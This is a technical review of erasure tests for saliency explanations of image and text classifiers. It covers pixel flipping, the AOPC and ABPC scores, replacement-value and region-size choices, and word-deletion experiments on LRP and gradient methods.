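# Erasure tests for explanations of neural classifiers: from pixel flipping and word deletion to later masking studies

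## Relevance scores and the problem of checking them

An erasure test checks an explanation of a neural network's prediction. Many explanation methods give each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, a score for how much it contributed to the network's decision. The tester deletes or overwrites the highest-scoring pixels or words, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes. A large change counts in favour of the explanation. If deleting pixels or words at random changes the output as much, the explanation has failed. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a general form of the test for images, and Arras and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied it to text.

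### What a classifier puts out

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one score for each class it can choose between. Write *f_c(x)* for the score of class *c*. These raw scores, or logits, can take any value. Most networks then pass them through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

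$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Deleting part of an input can affect a class's logit and its probability differently. Suppose two classes have logits 5 and 1, so the first has a probability of about 0.98. Deleting a word that had raised both logits by 2 lowers them to 3 and −1 but leaves the probability unchanged. A class's probability can also rise only because another class's logit fell, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images typical of a class.

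Saturation is another difficulty. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe two inputs whose sum goes through a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets credit for the whole rise in the output from 0.5 to 1. If both are 100, each gets credit for half of that rise, 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the sum.

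### How the explanation methods work

An explanation method takes the classifier, one input and one class, and returns a relevance score for every part of the input. The scores can be drawn as a picture called a heatmap or saliency map.

Sensitivity analysis scores an input by the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes when the input changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient for all pixels in a single backward pass and keep the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. Samek and colleagues object that such a map shows which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, rather than what in the picture led the network to classify it as a car.

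Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input were zero. Setting an input to zero is one particular way of removing it, and estimating the effect this way takes little computation.

Both methods break down where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′*, for instance a black image, to the actual input:

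$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to *f_c(x)* − *f_c(x′)*, a property known as completeness.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The method runs an image network's layers in reverse, from the output back to the pixels, using flipped versions of the trained filters and setting negative values to zero along the way. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that deconvolution differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats negative values. This treatment also prevents the map from showing evidence against a class.

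Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The same paper introduced a removal test that flips single pixels in two-valued images, which Samek and colleagues later extended to colour images. LRP starts with the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In the basic rule, a neuron *i* with activation *a_i* receives from each neuron *j* above it a share proportional to what it had sent there through the weight *w_ij*:

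$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

A conservation rule requires relevance to have the same total in every layer, so the pixel scores sum to *f(x)*. Positive scores are evidence for the class and negative scores are evidence against it. Conservation alone does little to constrain the individual scores. Bach and colleagues construct a decomposition that satisfies it but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which is rarely realistic. LRP is therefore a family of rules. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks with piecewise-linear activations, if bias terms are included.

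*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the small feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and discards negative totals. The result is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the standard networks of the time.

In many text networks, an attention layer gives each word's internal vector a weight and passes on the weighted average. These attention weights sum to one. They are already part of the model, and people often read them as relevance scores.

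LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the classifier as a black box. It makes thousands of copies of an input, with random words removed or random image patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the relevance scores.

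Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the *d* inputs as the players. With *v(S)* for the expected output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known, the score of input *i* is

$$r_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

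where *N* is the set of all inputs. This is the average change that input *i* makes when it joins the others, over all orders of joining. Few classifiers can run with inputs simply absent, so in practice one has to approximate *v(S)*, for example by averaging over values from the training data.

### Why the scores need a test

These methods give different answers even for trivial functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both and the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3. Along the straight line from baseline to input, *x*₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley method changes the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time. Whichever changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half the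 credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function would settle the choice.

On real models, different methods give widely differing explanations. Krishna and colleagues, cited in Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace measured how well the attention weights in a recurrent text network matched gradient scores, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler network that only averages word vectors, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, so the agreement depends on the model as well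 as the method.

Jain and Wallace also found that a single prediction can have two incompatible attention maps. For one negative film review, the network's own weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that highlighted "was" without changing the output of 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether this disqualifies attention depends on how one defines explanation. They added that such substitute weights do badly on a simple diagnostic they devised.

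Nobody can settle these disputes by looking up the right answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so every evaluation relies on a proxy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgments of the maps measure plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, rather than faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

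In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected how the model worked.

People may also rate an explanation poorly even though it correctly shows what the classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and for one post the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These odd-looking results exposed the classifier's reliance on message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. More recently, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared six explanation methods on image models with a planted shortcut, a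 cue that predicts the label without being part of the object. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut.

### The handwritten "3"

Explanations of image classifiers can be checked against a reference that looks more objective, the outline of the object or a box drawn around it. Selvaraju and colleagues used boxes to compare methods on one network. Boxes derived from Grad-CAM missed the object in 56.5% of images, and those from gradient maps missed it in 61.1%. These error rates are a fair measure of how well a map locates objects, but much weaker evidence of what the classifier used. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also receives credit, and the surroundings may well have helped the network.

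Samek and colleagues give a clearer example, an image of a handwritten "3". A heatmap that highlights the whole digit looks right but doesn't explain the classification, because those pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The horizontal bar in the middle and the gaps on the left together distinguish it, and the blank pixels in those gaps count as evidence because an 8 would have ink there.

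They then ran LRP on a network trained on such digits and asked for the evidence that the same image was a 9. LRP gave negative scores to the blank area at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, and positive scores to the blank area at the lower left, where a 9 has no stroke either. If the heatmap were checked against an outline of the ink, all of these scores would count as errors. A network trained without any 3s could not have learned what the gaps mean, so even the correct heatmap depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the picture.

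### The removal assumption

Without an answer key, one can still change the input and watch the output. A heatmap amounts to a claim about which inputs mattered, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure as a "stress test" of that claim. The test rests on a premise, the removal assumption: taking away the inputs that matter most to a model changes its output most. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input *x* with the parts in the set *S* removed, and define the drop

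$$\Delta(S) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S})$$

If *S\** contains the *k* inputs that matter most to the model's score for class *c*, the assumption is that

$$\Delta(S^*) \ge \Delta(T) \quad \text{for every other set } T \text{ of } k \text{ inputs.}$$

The set *S\** of inputs that the classifier relies on most is unknown, so the tester erases the *k* inputs that an explanation scores highest and measures the drop in the classifier's output. The tester compares this drop with the drop for a rival explanation or a random ranking, and judges the one with the larger drop "more faithful". This judgment assumes that erasing the inputs the classifier relies on most causes the largest drop. The assumption can fail when several inputs carry the same information or when the damaged input resembles nothing in the training data.

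### The choices in a test

The formula leaves a good deal open, and the gaps matter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and prove that some of them can rank the same two explanations of one prediction in opposite orders. In their view no criterion is simply the correct one, and a tester has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. Anyone who builds a test on removal has to decide at least the following:

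- The unit removed. It may be a pixel, a square block, a patch of similar colour, a word or a fragment of a word. Units larger than the explanation's own need a rule for combining scores, and a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map cannot really rank pixels within one cell.
- The order, and how far to go. Most relevant first (MoRF) should make the output fall quickly, and least relevant first (LeRF) should leave it standing for as long as possible. Some tests remove one fixed set in a single step. Others start from an emptied input and put the top-ranked parts back.
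- The replacement value. A removed pixel has to become something: black, an average colour, noise, or content from a generative model. Paint the gaps of the handwritten "3" in the background colour and nothing changes, so a test with that replacement could never register the missing strokes.
- The output measured. The logit, the probability and the bare question of whether the predicted label changes can all give different results. Shanklin and colleagues hold the class fixed at the one the model chose for the intact input; otherwise the score might switch to a different class halfway through.
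- Whether to retrain. Most tests query the original model on damaged inputs. The alternative is to train a new model on inputs with the same parts removed, which gets rid of the unfamiliar inputs but changes the question, from what this model used to what a model could still learn from the rest.

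## The first image tests: pixel flipping and region perturbation

Removal tests for heatmaps began with an experiment on handwritten digits in the paper that introduced LRP. Bach and colleagues saw no clear way to judge a heatmap except by looking at it, and they offered pixel flipping as "a starting point". In the same year, Samek and colleagues turned pixel flipping into a procedure for colour photographs that researchers still use in 2026.

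### Flipping handwritten digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images. Bach and colleagues rescaled them so that white paper is −1 and black ink is 1. Very few pixels lie in between, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turns ink into paper or paper into ink. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and reached 99.2% accuracy. For every digit, they computed LRP scores for one class, sorted the pixels by score, flipped them in that order and tracked the network's outputs. They averaged the results over the threes and fours in the test set, 1,011 and 983 images by their count.

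In one run they flipped only blank pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The output for the correct class fell fast, and the network began to classify the 3s as 8s. So the network did rely on the gaps at the left of a 3, as the heatmaps had indicated. Flipping can test for this because it fills the gaps with ink.

When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels, whether ink or paper, the output again fell sharply. When they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, it fell very slowly. This contrast is the main evidence that the scores separate the pixels the network uses from those it does not.

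To test negative scores, they computed the heatmap for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against that class. The output for the true class dropped sharply in both cases they tried. When they used heatmaps for "eight" on images of threes, the network classified the altered digits as eights after an intermediate number of flips. When they used heatmaps for "nine" on images of fours, the output for "nine" rose only moderately, and the result looked like "a noisy blob on top of a stick".

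Bach and colleagues repeated the runs that flipped pixels with positive and near-zero scores for all ten digits, comparing the output for the true class with the highest output among the wrong ones. Flipping high-scoring pixels soon gave a wrong class the highest output. That class depended on the handwriting as well as the digit, so destroying the evidence for a 7 doesn't always lead to the same wrong class.

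Flipping a pixel reverses the information it carries rather than removing it. Adding ink to the left-hand gaps of a 3 removes evidence for a 3 and adds evidence for an 8, and a fall in the output for "three" does not distinguish between these two effects. The curves therefore show that the high-scoring pixels matter, but not how the network would behave without the information they carry.

Bach and colleagues also admit that digits give their method a "mild bias", because networks learn digits well and what they learn is probably closer to what people look for than it would be in natural scenes. They expected photographs to cause a different problem, because a pixel in a photograph has no obvious opposite. A grey box may hide a flower, but it hides a grey road or a koala's fur poorly.

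### One paper, two versions

The paper that extended the test to photographs exists in two versions, which differ in ways that matter to anyone using it. Samek and colleagues posted the first in 2015. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* received a manuscript in June 2016, published it online that August and printed it in November 2017, so citations of the work carry different years. Between the two versions, one author's name changed from Sebastian Bach to Sebastian Lapuschkin.

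Both versions report the same main experiment but have different appendices. The 2015 appendix compares four replacement values and defines two tools for comparing them, the least-relevant-first order and the area between perturbation curves. The printed journal article omits this material and has an appendix on region sizes instead.

### The procedure for photographs

Samek and colleagues replace the single pixel with a location that can be a pixel or a block of pixels, and the flip with any function *g* that removes the information there. A heatmap enters the test only as an ordered list of locations,

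$$\mathcal{O} = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L),$$

with the highest-scoring location first. If the locations are blocks, the tester also has to turn the pixel scores inside each block into one score, for instance by adding them up.

The test then damages the image one location at a time. In the most-relevant-first order (MoRF), the sequence of images is

$$x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{MoRF}},\, r_k\big) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L.$$

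Each step alters the image left by the previous one, so the damage accumulates. The ranking comes from the intact image and stays fixed. If two regions carry the same information, an explanation may rightly rank both near the top, yet the output may hardly change until both are removed.

The score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the output over all steps and all images:

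$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over the images. A larger AOPC means the output fell further or sooner. For a single image, AOPC is the average of the drops Δ(*S*) for the top region, the top two regions and so on, including a first term that is always zero. Shanklin and colleagues show that AOPC scores each damaged input exactly as a one-step removal test does, and differs only in which sets of inputs it removes.

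Averaging over the steps gives early falls more weight. If *d_j* is the fall that occurs at step *j*, then for one image

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{j=1}^{L} (L+1-j)\,d_j .$$

A fall at the first step counts *L* times and a fall at the last step counts once. AOPC therefore measures the order in which regions are removed as well as which regions are selected, and two rankings that remove the same regions by the end can have very different scores.

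The 2015 appendix adds the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), which removes the regions from the bottom of the list upwards:

$$x^{(0)}_{\text{LeRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{LeRF}},\, r_{L+1-k}\big)$$

The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF outputs:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

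Take an invented image with three regions, for which the network's output starts at 0.9.

| Regions removed | MoRF output | Fall from 0.9 | LeRF output | Gap between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The falls add up to 1.4, and dividing by four gives an AOPC of 0.35. The gaps add up to 0.68, which gives an ABPC of 0.17. Applying the AOPC formula to the LeRF outputs gives 0.18, and ABPC is always the difference between these two areas, here 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.17. A ranking scores higher on ABPC if it puts the important regions first and the unimportant ones last. AOPC does not measure whether the unimportant regions come last if the test stops early.

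The two curves meet at the end here because both orders have by then removed all three regions. They may not meet in a test that stops early, and *L* then needs a different value in each formula. If a tester ranks 600 regions and stops after 100 steps, *L* has to be 600 in the LeRF recursion, so that removal starts with the least relevant region, and 100 in the average. If *L* were 100 in both, the LeRF run would remove the 100 most relevant regions in reverse order.

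Published scores also differ in their denominators. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports both AOPC and ABPC but leaves out the zero term and divides by the number of steps. On the invented image this would give 0.47 and 0.23 instead of 0.35 and 0.17. The ranking of explanation methods stays the same, and with 100 steps the difference is only 1%, but with a handful of steps it is large enough to distort comparisons between papers. Normalised versions of AOPC, covered in a later section, address the more serious problem of comparing scores between models.

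### The experiment on three image collections

Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and LRP with a random ranking of regions. They used two existing, unmodified networks with the same architecture. One recognises 205 kinds of places and was trained on about 2.4 million photographs from the MIT Places collection. The other recognises the objects in ImageNet and was trained on 1.2 million images. They tested the places network on 5,040 images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another collection of scenes, and the ImageNet network on the first 5,040 images from the ImageNet challenge set ILSVRC2012.

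Each heatmap explained the class that the network had predicted, whether or not it was correct, so the test needed no labels. The regions were non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, so 100 steps replaced 15.7% of it. Samek and colleagues chose this size partly because it let them damage a substantial part of the image in 100 steps, the most they could feasibly run, and partly because it roughly matches the size of the networks' filters.

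They filled each region with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. This produced about five million damaged images for each ranking on each collection. Two configurations took around 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

They use uniform noise because they define a region as highly relevant if replacing its content in *arbitrary* ways lowers the output. A replacement designed to look natural would bring in the assumptions of the model that produced it, and a carefully chosen one might exploit a special weakness of the network. The definition also explains why their results do not conflict with research on adversarial examples, in which tiny changes guided by the gradient flip a network's decision. Those changes affect the whole image and move it in one specific direction, whereas the removal test replaces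 small areas with random values.

### LRP first, sensitivity analysis last

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random ranking. Sensitivity analysis did worst. The order stayed the same when Samek and colleagues ran the networks with dropout (a training technique that disables random neurons) switched on.

They think sensitivity analysis does poorly because it measures how changes to a picture would affect the score. In a street photograph that the network classifies as "scooter", the gradient can be large on the empty road, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. But the empty road is poor evidence for a scooter, so filling it with noise barely lowers the score. Deconvolution does better, but its maps are noisier than those of LRP. They think this is because it discards negative evidence and does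 not normalise its scores.

The oddest result came from SUN397, where the curve for sensitivity analysis lay below the random one, so the regions with the largest gradients mattered less to the output than regions chosen at random. On MIT Places, with the same network, sensitivity analysis clearly beat the random ranking, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues point out that the network was trained on MIT Places photographs and that SUN397 images lie outside that distribution. Gradients describe how the function varies near an image, and where training has not shaped the function, these variations may mean little. LRP and deconvolution depend less on them and so are less affected.

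This is plausible, but they offer no separate experiment to confirm it, and the argument also casts doubt on the test. The test measures the network's outputs on photographs with a hundred squares of coloured noise, which are presumably much further from anything in the training data than SUN397's ordinary photographs of scenes. If the network's function is unreliable around SUN397 images, we should hesitate to trust its outputs on the noisy ones.

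AOPC values also depend on the images. Every method beat the random ranking by more on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene collections. Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to clutter. In their account, a cluttered scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere, so a random ranking also hits relevant regions, while the background matters less in a photograph of a single object.

AOPC also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they computed AOPC at successive stages of training and found that it rose along with the network's accuracy. They suggest that AOPC could be used to judge a network without labelled data. The result also means that a difference in AOPC between two networks cannot be attributed to the heatmaps alone.

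They also measured the complexity of each heatmap, on the view that a good map highlights only the relevant regions. LRP maps compressed to smaller files than the other two kinds for almost every image. This result agrees with AOPC but adds little, since a blank map would compress best even though it explains nothing.

### Four ways to fill a region

Uniform noise was one of four replacements that the 2015 appendix compares:

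- Uniform noise draws each pixel's colour at random from all possible colours.
- Dirichlet noise also draws random colours, but from a distribution adjusted to the colour statistics of real images. Photographs are not neutral grey on average. Pixels near the top, for example, are often bright because of the sky.
- The constant replacement gives each pixel the average colour of that position over all images, so neighbouring pixels in a region can still differ.
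- Blur smooths the region with a Gaussian filter, whose width parameter is 3 pixels. It is the only one of the four that keeps some of the local information.

The comparison used SUN397, LRP heatmaps and the logit as the output. With blurring, the MoRF curve stayed fairly flat because the network could still classify images whose most relevant regions were blurred. Constant replacement did not produce an abrupt fall either. Both kinds of noise gave much larger ABPC values because they made the MoRF curve fall much further than the LeRF curve. The LeRF curve also fell faster with noise, which means that noise did some harm even in regions the heatmap rated as irrelevant.

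The appendix describes ABPC as a joint indicator of the heatmap method, the function that scores the class and the replacement. When the network and heatmaps are held fixed, a larger ABPC suggests a more effective replacement. The comparison used only LRP heatmaps, however, so it does not show whether the same replacement would work best with heatmaps from another method.

The two versions of the paper also differ on what a replacement should do. According to the 2015 appendix, an ideal replacement removes information without adding false structure or moving the image far from the data manifold, the range of images that resemble real ones. The printed article treats testing the classifier *off* this manifold as an advantage of uniform noise. The appendix's aim suits a tester who wants to know how the network behaves on normal images, while the article's suits one who wants to treat all regions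 alike and make no assumptions about what belongs in them.

The choice of replacement value can still decide a comparison. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) found that their explanation method beat an LRP variant when pixels were replaced with a mean colour, but not when they were blurred. A later section covers work on replacement values after Samek and colleagues.

### The size of the regions

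For the printed article, Samek and colleagues repeated the experiment with single pixels and with squares 3, 5 and 19 pixels wide. They left out the random ranking to save computing time and used sensitivity analysis as the baseline. At every size, the best results came from the version of LRP that adds a constant ε to the basic rule's denominators to keep them away from zero.

Second place depended on the size of the squares. Deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis with squares 9 and 19 pixels wide but lost to it with smaller ones. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution maps show many patterns that look like these filters. Changing a square about as large as a filter removes the filter's whole response, while changing a single pixel barely affects it. LRP tends to mark the outlines of objects, and damage to an outline has a noticeable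 effect even when the squares are small.

The size of the region also changes how much of the image a fixed number of steps destroys. A hundred single pixels are about 0.2% of an image of this size, while a hundred squares of 19 by 19 pixels are about 70%, so a ranking measured with single pixels describes only the early part of the removal. The finding that deconvolution beats sensitivity analysis holds for regions of about filter size or larger, a qualification missing from the main experiment.

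### Inventors testing their own method

Samek and four colleagues designed the test, and all five had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP, the method the test ranked first. They respond to the suspicion of bias by arguing that the test's assumption, that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, is independent of the conservation principle on which LRP rests. They add that the setting slightly disfavours LRP. They had designed LRP for classifiers with two classes, where an output of zero means maximal uncertainty, but the networks in the test had learned a task with many classes, where zero need not mean that. They also kept the LRP settings from the earlier paper and did not optimise them for the test.

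The argument about conservation is sound, though limited. AOPC uses the scores only to rank regions. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding the same amount to each, would leave the result unchanged, so whether the scores add up to the output doesn't affect the test.

A method can also gain an advantage when the test measures something close to what the method computes. LRP divides up the network's output for an image, and the removal test measures how much of that output is lost when parts of the image are destroyed. Sensitivity analysis describes the effect of a very small change, whereas replacing a region with noise is a large change. Its poor result is good evidence that gradient size is a bad guide to what happens when regions are removed, but much weaker evidence that gradient maps are unfaithful to what they were meant to measure.

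The number of variants also matters. The main experiment included three versions of LRP, and the one with ε = 100 did much better than the one with ε = 0.01. For the study of region sizes, Samek and colleagues dropped the weaker of these and added one with ε = 1, which beat both much larger and much smaller values. Researchers soon used flipping to develop LRP as well. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) first confirmed on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that flipping the highest-scoring pixels first lowers the output faster than flipping pixels in random or lowest-first order. It then used the area under the flipping curve to compare ways of extending LRP to another type of layer. This is a sensible use of the test, but once developers choose a method's rules by their flipping scores, a later win on the same test is weaker evidence that the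 method is faithful.

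## The first text tests: word deletion and representation erasure

A neural text classifier receives each word as a list of numbers, so a tester who deletes a word has to decide which numbers should stand for it, much as a tester who hides part of a photograph has to decide what to put in its place. Leila Arras and colleagues adapted the image test to text in 2016. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used erasure to compute explanations rather than to check them.

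### Three papers called "Arras et al."

Three early papers share a first author and appeared close together:

- Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, applied LRP to text for the first time. This short workshop paper covers one network and two deletion experiments.
- *What is relevant in a text document?* is a longer study by the same five authors, with three networks and a third deletion experiment. They posted a first version in December 2016 and the journal *PLOS ONE* published the article in August 2017, so citations give either year.
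- Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, repeated the test on a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time.

Montavon, Müller and Samek co-wrote all three papers and the one that introduced LRP, so here too LRP's inventors were testing their own method.

### From vector dimensions to word scores

A text network represents each word by an embedding, a vector of numbers in which words with similar uses get similar values. For their topic classifiers, Arras and colleagues took ready-made vectors with 300 dimensions from a system called word2vec. An explanation method then returns 300 scores for every word. To get a single score for the word at position *t*, they add up the scores of its dimensions:

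$$R_t = \sum_i R_{i,t}$$

With LRP, these terms can be negative, and the sign of the total shows whether the word counts for or against the class. With sensitivity analysis, each term is a squared partial derivative, so the total is the squared length of the word's gradient and is never negative. Arras and colleagues point out that using the length instead of its square would not affect the deletion test, since both rank the words in the same order. Other ways of combining the dimensions could change that order, such as keeping only the largest value, as Simonyan and colleagues did with colour channels.

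To delete a word, they set its whole vector to zero. This leaves a gap in the text, so the words on either side don't become adjacent. They score all the words once, on the intact text, and keep the resulting ranking as they delete more words, as Samek and colleagues do with image regions.

Arras and colleagues also used zero vectors for words that word2vec does not cover, so these networks had already encountered some. Zero is therefore a less unfamiliar replacement than a square of coloured noise in a photograph, although a text with fifty gaps is still unusual. Because deleting an unknown word changes nothing, they ran a second random baseline that picked only words with a word2vec vector. It gave almost the same results as the ordinary random baseline.

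### Three experiments on newsgroup posts

*What is relevant in a text document?* uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. Arras and colleagues removed the message headers, which Ribeiro and colleagues had found their own newsgroup classifier using as a shortcut. They also kept only the first 400 tokens (essentially words) of each post.

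The three networks are convolutional. Each has 600 or 800 filters that slide along the text, and the network keeps only each filter's highest value in the post. A final layer turns these values into twenty class scores. The networks differ mainly in filter width, which is one, two or three words, and all three classify about 80% of the test posts correctly.

For the deletion experiments, Arras and colleagues kept the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens and deleted up to 50 words from each. Fifty words made up between an eighth and a half of the text, depending on the post. They tracked the share of posts that the network classified correctly.

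| Posts at the start | Class that the scores explain | Words deleted first | Expected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest-scoring | Falls from 100% |
| Misclassified | True class | Lowest-scoring | Rises from 0% |
| Misclassified | Wrong class chosen by the network | Highest-scoring | Rises from 0% |

LRP produced the largest change in every experiment. On the correctly classified posts, Arras and colleagues had already found that deleting the words ranked highest by sensitivity analysis lowered accuracy much faster than deleting words at random, though not as fast as using LRP's ranking. So gradients help find words that affect the network's predictions.

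LRP and sensitivity analysis often agree on the most important word. Arras and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings for the network with two-word filters on 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics. The methods picked the same top word in 81.9% of posts, but the same top two in only 42.6% and the same top four in 4.0%, so a test that deleted only one word would hardly have separated them.

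Accuracy is a coarse measure, however. If deleting ten words lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.51, the post still counts as correctly classified. Computing it also requires the true labels, unlike the image test of Samek and colleagues, which followed the score of the class the network had predicted.

A later summary, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017), reports the same kind of experiment for 4,154 documents. That is probably the number of longer posts the network had classified correctly, since the first experiment uses only those.

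### Words that count against a class

Misclassified posts can be used to test negative scores. Suppose a network assigns a medical post to the space group because the post mentions astronauts and a shuttle. If LRP works, those words get negative scores for the class "medicine". Deleting them should remove the evidence for "space" and lead the network to classify the post correctly.

Sensitivity analysis gives no negative scores. In one post about space, Arras and colleagues found that LRP marked the word "ride" as strong evidence against every class they examined except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gave it a mildly positive score. The words at the bottom of a sensitivity ranking mostly have a gradient of zero. In these networks, a word has a zero gradient if no filter reaches its highest value at that word, and deleting such a word usually doesn't change the output.

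This is why sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion on the misclassified posts. Accuracy on those posts starts at zero and can only rise. Random deletion sometimes removes a misleading word, whereas deleting from the bottom of a sensitivity ranking mostly removes words that have no effect.

The failure matters to anyone who wants to know which words pushed a network towards a mistake, but a method whose scores have no sign could hardly have passed this test. Explaining the wrong class that the network predicted is a fairer comparison, because both methods' top-ranked words are then deleted first. LRP did best in that comparison too.

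### Why deletion curves do not compare models

*What is relevant in a text document?* also covers a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which received only weighted word counts. It was as accurate as the networks, at 80.1%, but Arras and colleagues left it out of the deletion experiments. Removing a word from a list of counts differs from putting a zero vector into a sequence, and even the same deletion can affect two classifiers very differently. A steeper curve might therefore reflect the model rather than its explanations, as with AOPC on images.

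They also compared the models by condensing each post into a sum of its word representations, weighted by relevance score, and measuring how accurately a simple separate classifier could sort the posts by topic from these summaries. The summaries from the best network gave 80.8% accuracy and those from the support vector machine 79.8%. This test measures how much information about the topic the high-scoring words carry, but it doesn't establish whether the original model used them.

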